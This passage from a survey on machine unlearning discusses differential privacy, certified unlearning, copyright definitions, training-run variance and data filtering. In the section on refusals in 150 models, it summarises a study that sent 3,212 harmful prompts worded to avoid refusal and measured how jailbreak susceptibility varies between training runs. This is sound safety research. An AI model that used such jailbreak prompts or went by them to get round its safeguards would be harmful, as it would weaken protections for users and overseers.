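Private training made VaultGemma considerably less capable. It scored 39% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to everyday descriptions, while the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 61%. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11% and Gemma 3 scored 40%. VaultGemma's developers compare it to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 is probably not due to privacy, because Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe.

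Private models make false claims where they failed to learn something, rather than leaving blanks. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained a 6-billion-parameter model further on Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI products and related subjects that were new to it. They then asked it to write articles on those subjects and checked each claim. On average, 38% of claims were correct without privacy, 34% at ε = 16 and 32% at the stricter setting of ε = 8. The private model at ε = 8 was thus about as accurate as the model that had never trained on the articles, which scored 33%. Both still wrote whole articles, in which most of the claims were wrong.

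### Certified unlearning for neural networks

A company can instead wait for a deletion request and add noise only then, but proving that this works for neural networks has been difficult. Neel and colleagues (2021), like most others who offered guarantees around that time, assumed convex problems. Later work still required smooth loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces). Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues removed both assumptions in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025).

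Their main method first shrinks the original weights, if necessary, to an overall length of at most C₀. It then trains the model further on the retain set, limiting the size of each update and adding random noise to every weight at each step. After the shrinking, the original model and one trained without the forget set are at most 2C₀ apart. The later steps never use the forget set, so they add no new information about it, and the noise gradually obscures the remaining difference. A formula gives the amount of noise that is enough, based on the size limits, the learning rate and the number of steps.

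This procedure gives (ε, δ)-unlearning for any loss function and any original training procedure, as long as the company carries out the noisy steps as described. Ordinary training on the retain set afterwards does not weaken the guarantee. But it is the same kind of guarantee that Sekhari and colleagues give. It compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps, and those steps could have damaged both models in the same way.

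The damage can be severe. In one experiment with small photographs in ten categories, C₀ was 20 and the noise on each weight had a standard deviation of 0.25. Because the network had about 20,000 weights, the noise in a single step had a typical length of about 35, greater than the length of the model's entire weight vector. Accuracy fell almost to zero within 30 steps but recovered quickly with ordinary training, which suggests that something useful had survived.

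Koloskova and colleagues removed a random tenth of the data at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. To reach 40% accuracy on the photographs, their method needed 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 for retraining from scratch. Reaching 50% took 23 passes, compared with 30 for retraining. They also tested a network with fixed layers that others had trained on public images, and unlearned only the three layers on top. On a task with 100 categories, their method reached 60% accuracy after 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. Private training never got above 20% on that task, even with the much weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

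The savings shrink as the accuracy target rises, and these networks are tiny. The total noise grows with the number of weights, which Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge is an obstacle to scaling up. Their experiments give little reason to expect a useful certificate for a language model with billions of parameters.

### Closeness of weights and closeness of outputs

Many papers measure success by the distance between the weights of the unlearned model and those of a retrained one. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, argue that this distance is a poor measure of how similarly the two models behave. Their example is a model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. With a = 1,000 and b = 1, increasing b by 0.01 changes the output for an input of 1 from 1,000 to 1,010. Swapping the two weights changes each by 999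 but leaves every output the same. Large networks can be changed in many such ways, so a small distance between weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for similar behaviour.

Alkhatib and colleagues extend the criticism to (ε, δ)-unlearning, where it goes too far. If two distributions of models are hard to tell apart, so is anything computed from the models, including their answers to any question. Huang and Canonne prove this for unlearning methods that store no extra information. The guarantee cannot make the answers harmless, since the retrained models may themselves give harmful ones. Alkhatib and colleagues prefer a direct limit on how often the model produces harmful or private content, which is a different target from the never-trained reference.

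Whether closeness of outputs is enough depends on how people can access the model. Suppose the safety team compares the answers of unlearned and retrained models on a list of questions and finds no difference. Someone with access to the weights could still train the unlearned model further, and knowledge that had only been hidden might come back faster than a retrained model would learn it. Matching answers don't rule this out, but a small ε and δ for the weights would, because that guarantee also covers anything computed from the weights, including the results of further training. The team can reasonably settle for close outputs if people can only use the assistant through a website and the questions cover what they are likely to ask, but it needs a stronger guarantee if the company publishes the weights.

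The team also has to choose a tolerance that someone can check. Suppose again that 20% of retrained models answer a question correctly, and that an unlearning method slightly exceeds the tolerance. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, about 26 retrained and 26 unlearned models would usually be enough to detect this. With ε = 0.1, it would take about 2,750 of each, and each retrained model requires a full training run.

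## Copyright as a worked case

In copyright, researchers have used a model never trained on the copyrighted work as a complete specification of what another model may output. Others then found gaps in this specification and proposed repairs. Vyas and colleagues call their version near access-freeness, after the access that a plaintiff must prove.

For each protected work C, someone supplies a "safe" model trained without it. A model is k-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt x and every possible output y,

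P(y given x, under the model) ≤ 2^k × P(y given x, under the safe model for C)

This is what "within k bits" of the safe model means, and each extra bit doubles the permitted ratio. The limit works in one direction only, unlike the (ε, δ) definition, which also stops a method from going too far.

Many outputs could count as copies of the same poem, such as the poem with one line changed. Summing the inequality over all of them shows that the model is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to produce a copy.

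Suppose the safe model has a 1 in 2^100 chance of writing something substantially similar to the poem, and k is 20. The real model's chance is then at most 2^20 × 2^−100 = 2^−80, or about 1 in 10^24. Even a millionfold increase leaves the chance negligible because the safe model's chance is so low. But if the prompt quotes half the poem and the safe model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing it, the same k gives a limit above 1, which any probability would satisfy.

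### Two models trained on separate halves

Retraining without each protected work would take one model per work, but Vyas and colleagues need only two models. They split the training data in half, with each protected work in only one half, and train a model on each half. The model that did not train on a work serves as the safe model for it. The combined model gives each possible output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales these up so that they add to 1. It is very unlikely to reproduce a poem that one model memorised, because the other model is unlikely to produce it.

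For example, suppose each half contains one poem, and each model recites its own poem half the time, never writes the other's, and otherwise behaves identically to the other model. The lower probability is then 0 for both poems. For every other output, it is half of what it would be without the poems, and scaling up restores it. The combined model never recites either poem, and no output is more than twice as likely as under either safe model, so k is 1.

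In general, this construction gives a k of at most log₂(1/overlap), where the overlap is the sum of the lower probabilities before scaling. The overlap is a half in this example. If it were an eighth, k would be at most 3.

Vyas and colleagues tested a variant that filters the outputs of a model trained on all the data. It discards any output that is more than 2^500 times as likely under this model as under one of the safe models. They trained image generators on small photographs, with copies of two extra images making up about 2% of the data. The filter discarded 3.5% of outputs, and none of the 2,000 images they sampled after filtering copied either extra image. A threshold this high can still catch exact copies, because they estimate that a safe model would produce a given photograph exactly only about once in 2^7680 attempts. That estimate does not cover near-copies, which a safe model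 is more likely to produce.

For text, the limit loosens as answers get longer. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, found that k grew roughly in proportion to length. In the larger of two language models that Vyas and colleagues tested, k averaged only 7% of the model's uncertainty about the next token. If that ratio held everywhere, copying a long passage would still be very unlikely. But the average is least reliable for the passages most at risk of being copied, because the predictions of the models trained on each half of the data differ most when one of them has memorised the passage.

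### Choosing the safe model

The never-trained reference would leave out only the one work, but the definition accepts as a safe model any model without access to that work, including one trained on the half of the data that lacks it or only on older material. Chen and colleagues object that a defendant could choose a different safe model for each work and prompt, and that a richer defendant could find more favourable ones. The remedy, as with the choice of training procedure, is to name the safe models before anyone examines the real one. Someone also has to decide whether a "work" is a chapter of Harry Potter, a volume or the whole series. Vyas and colleagues prefer a piece about the size of one output, because copyright does not protect an artist's overall style.

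*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses a single safe model for every work, with 1.8 billion parameters and trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method blends the safe model's predictions with those of a stronger model, while keeping the whole answer within a fixed budget of bits. Unused budget from easy tokens carries forward to later ones. Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75% of the measurable gap in copying between the stronger model and the safe one, with little loss of fluency. The main version limits the average difference (the KL divergence) rather than the ratio for every output, so the 2^k bound holds only under further assumptions.

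A safe model may also reproduce copyrighted material. Alkhatib and colleagues show recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader generated by an image model trained only on Creative Commons photographs. The model could presumably draw these characters because some of the photographs show costumes or toys. A second model that stays close to this one could draw Spider-Man just as often.

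### Many prompts, and prompts made of ideas

Cohen (2025, revised February 2026) showed that near access-freeness protects only against a single prompt chosen independently of the training data. Over several prompts, the permitted bits add up. With k at 20, five answers together may be up to 2^100 times as likely as under the safe model, which uses up the whole margin in the poem example. A smaller k only increases the number of prompts needed. Cohen proves that for any k above zero, some models meet the limit on every prompt and still let a user who sends enough prompts reconstruct the entire training set.

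The other failure needs only one prompt. Copyright protects the way an author expresses ideas, but anyone may use the ideas. In Cohen's example, a user describes the ideas of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*, rhyming advice about making one's way through life, and the model returns the whole book. Cohen proves that the two-halves construction allows this for some training procedures. If one half-model always answers such a description with the book, the book is the only output that both models could produce. The other model may give the book a tiny probability, but scaling up makes the book certain to appear. The theorem by Vyas and colleagues still holds, but the overlap on that prompt is so small, and k therefore so large, that the theorem no longer protects the book.

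Cohen calls a training procedure "tainted" if there is one fixed method, working for any dataset, by which a user who knows only the ideas of a work in the dataset can nearly always get the model to produce a copy of some training work. Such a user can't be at fault, since the method was fixed before anyone chose the data. Cohen argues that any definition of copyright protection should exclude tainted procedures, but near access-freeness doesn't exclude them.

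Cohen designed these procedures to fail, so the proofs show what the definition permits, not how ordinary models behave. Cohen also discusses an experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, who gave a protected image model the original caption of a training image. The model copied the image 0.4% of the time on a single attempt, but repeated attempts raised the chance of at least one copy to about 14%. Their version of the protection differed from the published one, so the result is good evidence of a weakness but does not conclusively refute the published version. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many ordinary settings.

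### Clean-room protection

Cohen's replacement definition applies clean-room design, a practice from the computer industry, to a person using a model. In clean-room design, a company makes a compatible product without copying by giving its engineers a description of what the original does, without giving them access to the original.

1. Choose a protected work and remove from the training data everything that stems from it, including copies, excerpts, translations and parodies, whether or not their makers had permission.
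2. Run the same training procedure on the remaining data, and let the user work with the resulting model in their usual way, with as many prompts as they like.
3. Find the chance that the user's finished piece is substantially similar to the chosen work, or to any protected work from which nothing in the data stems. If this is at most β for every choice of work, the user is "β-blameless".
4. The training procedure is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user who works with the real model has at most a κ chance of copying any protected work.

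Someone who pastes in a poem and asks for it back would copy it in the clean room too, so they aren't blameless and the definition doesn't protect them. A person who owns *Green Eggs and Ham* can still be blameless when writing their own children's book, as long as they are careful. Because β and κ describe the finished piece, they cover every prompt used to produce it. Cohen proves that, under mild assumptions, the definition excludes tainted procedures.

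Differentially private training provides this protection if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item stems from any protected work. Step 1 then removes at most one item, so the privacy guarantee for a single record applies directly. It also covers anything a user does with the model. The chance of copying a given work is therefore at most e^ε × β + δ. Adding this up over the N protected works from which something in the data stems, plus one more β for all the others, gives

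κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, κ is about 30 million times β, before counting δ. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 1 in 10 risk of copying, which requires a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A bestselling novelist who accepts only a 1 in a billion risk needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. Cohen's figures for these two cases, about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, are looser than the formula gives. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could manage 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, so the toast is borderline and the novelist should write without the model. Even with a δ as small as VaultGemma's, the δ term alone adds about 0.00002 to κ, which is 22,000 times the total risk the novelist accepts. The calculation is pessimistic because it counts every work as a risk for every user, including the Cat in the Hat for someone drawing a realistic bird.

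Golden datasets are hard to make, partly because duplicates are hard to remove. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) reports that some examples appeared more than 60,000 times in supposedly deduplicated language datasets. Duplicates are also a problem for the two-model construction. Vyas and colleagues extend it to works that appear in up to m items by training m + 1 models, which is infeasible at m = 60,000. *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024), a later method that combines two models, also requires each protected work to appear in only one model's training data. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items, which might be enough for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough for pretraining is infeasible.

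Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen admits to having no good argument that people can keep β low, beyond the fact that they manage to avoid copying every day. Cohen's proposed rule for who pays doesn't require checking whether the user is blameless. The model's provider would pay for infringement if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts for both sides could establish by examining the data.

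### What the law asks

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that copyright law doesn't use this counterfactual. The law considers whether the defendant actually copied from the plaintiff, and a defendant who did can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied the same thing from somewhere else. The judge Learned Hand wrote that a man who composed Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" anew, without ever having known it, would be its author. Lee and colleagues add an imaginary poet called Shmeats, who has written an identical ode. Someone who copied Shmeats can't plead that they would have copied Keats instead. Even unconscious copying counts, and a court held on that basis that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed an earlier song.

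Cohen agrees that the defence would fail, because the defendant did have access to the work through the model. The reply is that near access-freeness protects people by making similar outputs rare, and without a similar output there is no claim to defend against. This is a good answer when the safe model almost never copies, but the objection still applies in full when the safe model draws Spider-Man.

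*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that such definitions are both too strict and too lenient. The law lets people use the facts and ideas in a protected work, and sometimes parody it. A model that never trained on a song is unlikely to write a parody of it, so the two-halves construction would suppress the parody along with the copies. Andy Warhol's portraits of the singer Prince, which he based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, illustrate the leniency. A model trained on the portraits but not on the photograph could still reproduce what is protected in the photograph. Cohen's first step deals with this by removing the portraits too. Cohen accepts that the definition is too strict, but considers this acceptable in a sufficient condition for avoiding infringement.

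The counterfactual may be more useful to courts as evidence. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) includes "would similar outputs arise without access?" among four questions for evaluating an output, and reports that no court had yet ruled decisively on infringing outputs. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a new legal test, under which an output depends on a work if the model could not have generated it without that work. Neither approach settles whether the model itself is an illegal copy, so a company could meet every limit on outputs and still lose a case about the model itself. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that if a model contains copies in the legal sense, distributing its weights presumably makes more of them. Haviv and colleagues doubt that extracting a passage proves the model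 contains a copy, but note that a German court has taken the opposite view.

### Limits per prompt and per user

The safety team with the virus documents could make the same mistake if it compared its assistant with the reference one question at a time. Someone trying to assemble a method will ask many questions, each of which may look harmless. Suppose the team wants no series of 1,000 questions to make a working method more than twice as likely as it would be with the reference. A doubling is one bit, so dividing the limit equally allows 0.001 bits per answer. No answer could then be more than about 0.07% likelier than under the reference, and the team could never verify this by sampling answers.

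Stating the requirement for the whole series of questions, as Cohen does, is more practical. The test then compares what people have after using the assistant with what they have after using the reference model. The limit on questions should allow for several people pooling their answers. Differentially private training would remove the need for this limit, as Chen and colleagues note, but its guarantee is too weak for thousands of documents.

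Copyright can leave out people who set out to copy, because they are at fault. The team, however, wrote its specification because of people who set out to make a virus more dangerous, so it can't consider only blameless users. Its requirement has to hold for every user, including those who already know part of the method and choose their questions accordingly.

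## Measuring how much the reference varies between training runs

Suppose the safety team trains two models without the virus documents, and they disagree on a fifth of its questions. If the assistant also disagrees with one of them on a fifth of the questions, the team can't attribute that disagreement to the documents, because retraining alone can produce as much. The team needs to measure how much the retrained models differ from each other before it interprets how much the assistant differs from them.

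*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had compared training recipes by single scores, without measuring how much scores varied between runs of the same recipe. Rerunning an unchanged recipe with different seeds showed that the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance, which is the only variance the usual error bars cover.

### Where the differences come from

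The seed fixes the random initialisation and data order, but runs with the same seed still differ because of the hardware. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the rounding error depends on the order in which the partial sums arrive.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured these sources one at a time. They trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source, varying that source and fixing the others. The standard deviation in accuracy was between 0.22 and 0.25 percentage points when they varied only initialisation, data order or hardware arithmetic, and 0.26 when they varied everything at once. In every case, two models disagreed on nearly 11% of the test images.

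They then changed a single parameter by the smallest amount the computer could represent and kept everything else the same. This produced almost as much variation as all the other sources combined. Tiny differences grow during training, so the source of the initial difference hardly matters.

The variation from initialisation and the variation from data order don't simply add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much the loss of a language model with 300 million parameters varied between runs. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initialisation varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two variances added, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Each figure comes from just five models, so they are rough, but fixing the data order probably won't reduce the noise much.

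Hardware may matter less for some kinds of model. *The FID Lottery* (2026) describes 24 trainings of an image generator with the same seed, and attributes the usual spread in image quality to the seeded random choices rather than to the arithmetic. The reruns described below suggest that this is not true of language models.

### Similar scores, different answers

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) argued that variation between runs is mostly harmless. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points in test accuracy. But runs that did well on half of the test images scored barely better than average on the other half. Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.03 points between runs, so the models were almost equally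 good and differed mainly in which images they got wrong.

Any run will do for someone who just wants an accurate classifier, but different runs can classify the same image differently. About 36% of Jordan's runs classified a certain test image correctly, so a specification can give only a probability for that image.

Jordan also found exceptions. The underlying accuracy of classifiers trained on photographs varied about seven times as much when they were tested on sketches. One of two language models was unstable to fine-tune, and its underlying accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2 points. A safety team is likely to meet both conditions because it tests fine-tuned models on unusual requests.

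For language models, how much overall scores vary between training runs depends heavily on the test. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initialisation. The standard deviation between runs was 0.2 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, and 2.2 points on COPA, which has 100. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy between eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even with the data order fixed, although HellaSwag scores were again relatively stable.

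*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) allows a closer look at individual answers. It added 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones, making ten for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same text, but the seed changed both the initial parameters and the order of the data.

Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, though scores for gender bias varied widely. Agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. κ peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If a question has four options and both models choose each equally often, a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer about 62% of the time.

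Two of the ten largest models had a jump in loss during training and ended up with accuracy unusually far from that of the others. A team that trains only one reference could get such a run without knowing it.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used the same collection to track the average KL divergence between different seeds' predictions of the next token (a word or word piece) during training. All the models began by treating every token as about equally likely. Between steps 16 and 256 they became more alike as they learned which words are common, then moved apart until about step 2,000 as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again. The smallest models never did, and ended training about as far apart as they had started.

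Models trained from different seeds agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They disagreed more on rare words at the end of training than at the beginning. Virus documents are full of rare nouns, such as the names of strains and proteins, so the reference may vary most between training runs on the subject the safety team cares about.

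Results are similar for the text that models recite. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected about 150,000 training passages that a 1.6-billion-parameter model could complete word for word. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and retrained the model from scratch five times. On average, the new models could still complete about 41% of the passages, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, because near-copies remained in the data or because the text followed an obvious pattern.

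However, only 23% of the passages were completed by all five models. If the data alone decided which passages a model could complete, this figure would be 41%. If each model completed a random 41%, independently of the others, it would be about 1%. The data therefore have a large effect on which passages a model can complete, but for many passages the reference gives only a probability of completion.

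### Refusals in 150 models

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on safety behaviour. Chang and colleagues began with 75 existing models of 1 billion parameters, which other researchers had pretrained on 25 data recipes with three random seeds each. A data recipe is a body of text plus the choices made in filtering and mixing it. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

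Chang and colleagues collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 harmful prompts worded to avoid a refusal. An automated judge labelled the refusals, which gave each model a refusal rate for every prompt. To compare two models, they correlated these rates across the prompts and corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

| What differs between the two models | Average correlation |
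|---|---|
| Only the seed of the safety training | 0.984 |
| The pretraining run, with the same data recipe | 0.811 |
| The pretraining run and the data recipe | 0.779 |

Almost every model refuses the bluntest requests, so any two models would agree to some extent. The important measure is therefore how much the correlation falls from one row to the next. A new pretraining run lowers it by 0.173, and a new data recipe lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes.

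Chang and colleagues also found the drop between pretraining runs in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and when they used different safety data. The judge missed many refusals, so two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. The difference between the first two kinds of pair remained, but its size was uncertain because there were so few answers.

Reusing the seed barely reduced the variation between runs. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with the same initial parameters and data order. After safety training, models from the three runs correlated with one another at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models pretrained on the same data from different seeds. In a separate check, runs with the same seed had different parameters after one training step. By the end of training, their parameters were about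 94% as far apart as those of runs with different seeds.

Naming a seed therefore doesn't narrow the reference to a single model, even when the data stay the same. The company would also have to make its hardware's arithmetic repeatable. Summers and Dinneen did this for the software library they tested, though it reduced speed by about 15%. A large training run has many more sources of variation.

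A model's overall refusal rate depends more on the data. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the seed of the safety training for 19%. The 95% intervals are wide, at 12% to 70% for the recipe and 16% to 59% for the pretraining run, so the recipe may not matter more than the run. The differences among the 25 recipes are also much larger than the change from removing a few thousand documents from a dataset.

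Even so, a reference may roughly fix a rate while leaving individual answers open, which matters to anyone writing a specification. Of the prompts that one model answered at least nine times in ten, a model from another pretraining run on the same data answered only 61% that often. The safety team could reasonably require its assistant to refuse about as many of a thousand dangerous questions as the reference does. For most single questions, the team could only state how likely a retrained model would be to refuse.

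Refusal rates are noisier than we would expect from Jordan's argument. A single model's overall rate typically lay 3.4 points from the average for its data recipe. If a model's behaviour on each prompt varied independently of its behaviour on the others, this typical distance would be at most about 0.9 points with 3,212 prompts. Some models must therefore be more likely to refuse in general than others from the same recipe. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23% of the time, judged against the average of all six models from each recipe.

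Inferring a model's training data from its refusals is also hard. Comparing refusal rates on the full set of prompts matched every model to the other model from the same pretraining run, and 50 random prompts were enough 98% of the time. The same method identified the data recipe in only 24 of 50 cases. An auditor could therefore identify a model's pretraining run without knowing what data it was trained on.

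None of these models had more than 1 billion parameters. Larger models might agree more closely, as the trend Fehlauer and colleagues found suggests, but Chang and colleagues saw no steady improvement with size. For the data recipe they tested at all three sizes, the correlation between pretraining runs was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at 1 billion.

### Using the spread as a yardstick

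The safety team can measure this variation before it looks at its assistant, in four steps.

1. Choose the statistic, such as the share of dangerous questions that a model refuses, or how often two models give the same answer. Fix the questions and the scoring rule.
2. Train several references with different seeds, and put each through every stage of training. Decide in advance whether to keep runs that become unstable.
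3. Compare the references with one another.
4. Compare the assistant with the references, and count a gap only if it is large next to the differences among the references.

With 19 reference models, the team could flag an assistant that lies further from the rest than any of them does. If the assistant were a random draw from the reference, it would be the most unusual of the 20 models one time in 20, so the team would wrongly flag a good assistant 5% of the time. Anyone who checks data attribution against retrained models also needs to measure how much training runs vary.

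The choice of statistic affects how many runs the team needs. Scores based on the probability a model assigns to an answer usually vary less than counts of correct answers. On one science test, Madaan and colleagues found that the average score was 46 times its standard deviation when they counted correct answers, and 382 times when they used probabilities. However, this ratio can make a score look better than it is if the score barely changes whatever the training data.

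*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) instead divided the spread of scores among models trained on different data by the noise. When a test had a high ratio, small models' scores on it better predicted which dataset would produce the better large model. The team could likewise prefer questions where removing documents from the training data makes a visible difference.

Suppose the team wants to know whether removing the documents changes the refusal rate. It trains n models with the documents and n without them. If the standard deviation between runs is σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). To detect a true difference δ 80% of the time, with a false alarm 5% of the time, δ has to be about 2.8 times as large as that (1.96 + 0.84). Solving for n gives

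n = 2 × 2.8² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

With σ at 2 points and δ at 1 point, the team needs 63 runs per arm, or 126 in total. In the toy example with the numbers 2, 4 and 9, removing the 4 shifts the centre by 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of noise to shift is the same, so detecting this shift would also take 63 runs per arm. Removing the 9 shifts the centre by 2, which would take four runs per arm to detect.

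With the 3.4-point spread that Chang and colleagues observed, the team would need about 186 runs per arm to detect a 1-point change and eight to detect a 5-point change. The formula slightly underestimates the runs needed when that number is small, because the team also has to estimate σ. Chang and colleagues report that each of Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs took about 15,000 processor-hours, so 126 of them would take about 1.9 million.

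Training more references cannot make up for having only one assistant. Even if the team knew the reference distribution perfectly, it would miss a shift smaller than 2.8σ (5.6 points if σ is 2 points) more than one time in five. This may not matter to a team that only wants an assistant that could plausibly have come from the reference, but a team that wants to show that an unlearning method works in general also needs several original models.

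Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, found that many papers test a method by running it repeatedly on the same original model. They trained image classifiers with 75 different seeds and applied several unlearning methods ten times to each. For I original models, each unlearned J times, the variance of the average result is

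(1/I) × (variance between original models + variance between unlearning runs / J)

For one unlearning method, the variance in accuracy on the forgotten images averaged about 39 squared percentage points between original models and about 23 between unlearning runs on the same original. If one original model were unlearned ten times, the mean accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 6.4 percentage points, because repeated runs on one original don't reduce the variance between originals. Unlearning ten original models once each would reduce the standard deviation to about 2.5 points.

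### When the company can afford only one large run

One retrained reference is enough to show a very large difference. If the assistant answers 90% of the virus questions correctly and the reference answers 10%, variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the gap. For smaller gaps, the company needs a way to estimate that variation with less compute than retraining the reference many times.

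A developer could train several small references and assume that large models vary by a similar amount, but this would give a rough estimate at best, because the evidence on how size affects variation is mixed. Fehlauer and colleagues' results suggest that small models may overstate the variation, but the two unstable runs that van der Wal and colleagues found were both at their largest model size.

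The company could also compare versions of the large model saved near the end of its one run. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the initialisation in half of them and the data order in the other half. Tests whose scores fluctuated more between the last saved versions of a model also tended to vary more between separate runs (R² was 0.82 for initialisation and 0.86 for data order). This comparison requires no extra training and shows which tests are noisy, but it can't show which individual answers would change in another run, because the saved versions share almost all of their training.

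Repeating only the later stages of training has the same weakness. In the models Chang and colleagues studied, the safety-training seed accounted for 19 of the 51 percentage points of variance that did not come from the data recipe. A company that repeated only the safety training would therefore see about 60% of the true standard deviation in the overall rate. It would see far less of the variation in individual answers, because answers from models that shared a pretraining run correlated at 0.984.

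Starting the copies earlier captures more of the variation but takes more compute. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made a single small change to a copy of a network, then trained the original and the copy in the same way. Changing one parameter early in training led the two to different solutions, but this effect shrank quickly as the change was made later. Ordinary training noise, unlike a single change, continues throughout training. When Summers and Dinneen trained identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and then let the runs vary, the final models differed almost as much as if they had varied from the start. Copies that share the first tenth of training may therefore still show most of the variation, though that fraction may not hold for a large language model.

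Copies that share most of their pretraining can also look more alike than they are. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly pretrained language model and gave each different text for the last 0.1% to 1% of pretraining. After training on example conversations, the copies scored within about one point of each other on refusals, following instructions and general ability. They then reached very different results after identical further training. The differences could come from the data as well as from chance, so they do not measure retraining noise directly. But a company that uses copies split off late in pretraining to estimate how much training runs vary should put each copy through all of its remaining training before comparing them.

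## Building the reference by training without the data

The safety team needs a spread of references to compare with its assistant, and the most direct way to get each reference is to delete the documents and repeat the whole of training. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 2.3 × 10²² for one of these models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates costs by assuming that an H100, a widely used AI processor, costs $4 an hour and runs at about a third of its top speed. On those assumptions, pretraining would cost about $75,000 per model, or about $1.4 million for 19 references. For a model that needs a thousand times as much computation, a single reference would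 cost about $75 million.

Full retraining without the data produces one sample from the distribution of models the specification describes, as long as the team can find every document it wants to remove. Methods that use less compute also change something besides the documents, usually the training procedure or the size of the model.

### Retraining one shard at a time

In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues presented a way to train so that deleting an example later means repeating only part of the training. Their method, SISA, splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each shard and combines the models' answers, for instance by a vote. Each model receives its shard one slice at a time, and the developer saves a copy of the model after each slice. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model that received it, starting from the last copy saved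 before that example's slice.

With 20 equal shards, deleting one document takes at most a twentieth of the work of full retraining. Ten randomly scattered documents fall into about eight shards on average. Several thousand would almost certainly fall into all 20, so the safety team would have to retrain everything.

SISA gives an exact draw from a reference, but that reference is a vote among models that each trained on a fraction of the data. This is the right reference for a company that deployed such a system from the start. The safety team's assistant, however, is a single model trained on everything, and 20 models that each trained on a twentieth of the text would probably know much less than it does about any subject.

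### Filtering before pretraining

A company that hasn't yet trained its model can get one never trained on the data for little more than the cost of the training run it already planned. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter that used less than 1% as much computation as training. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored many of them, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%.

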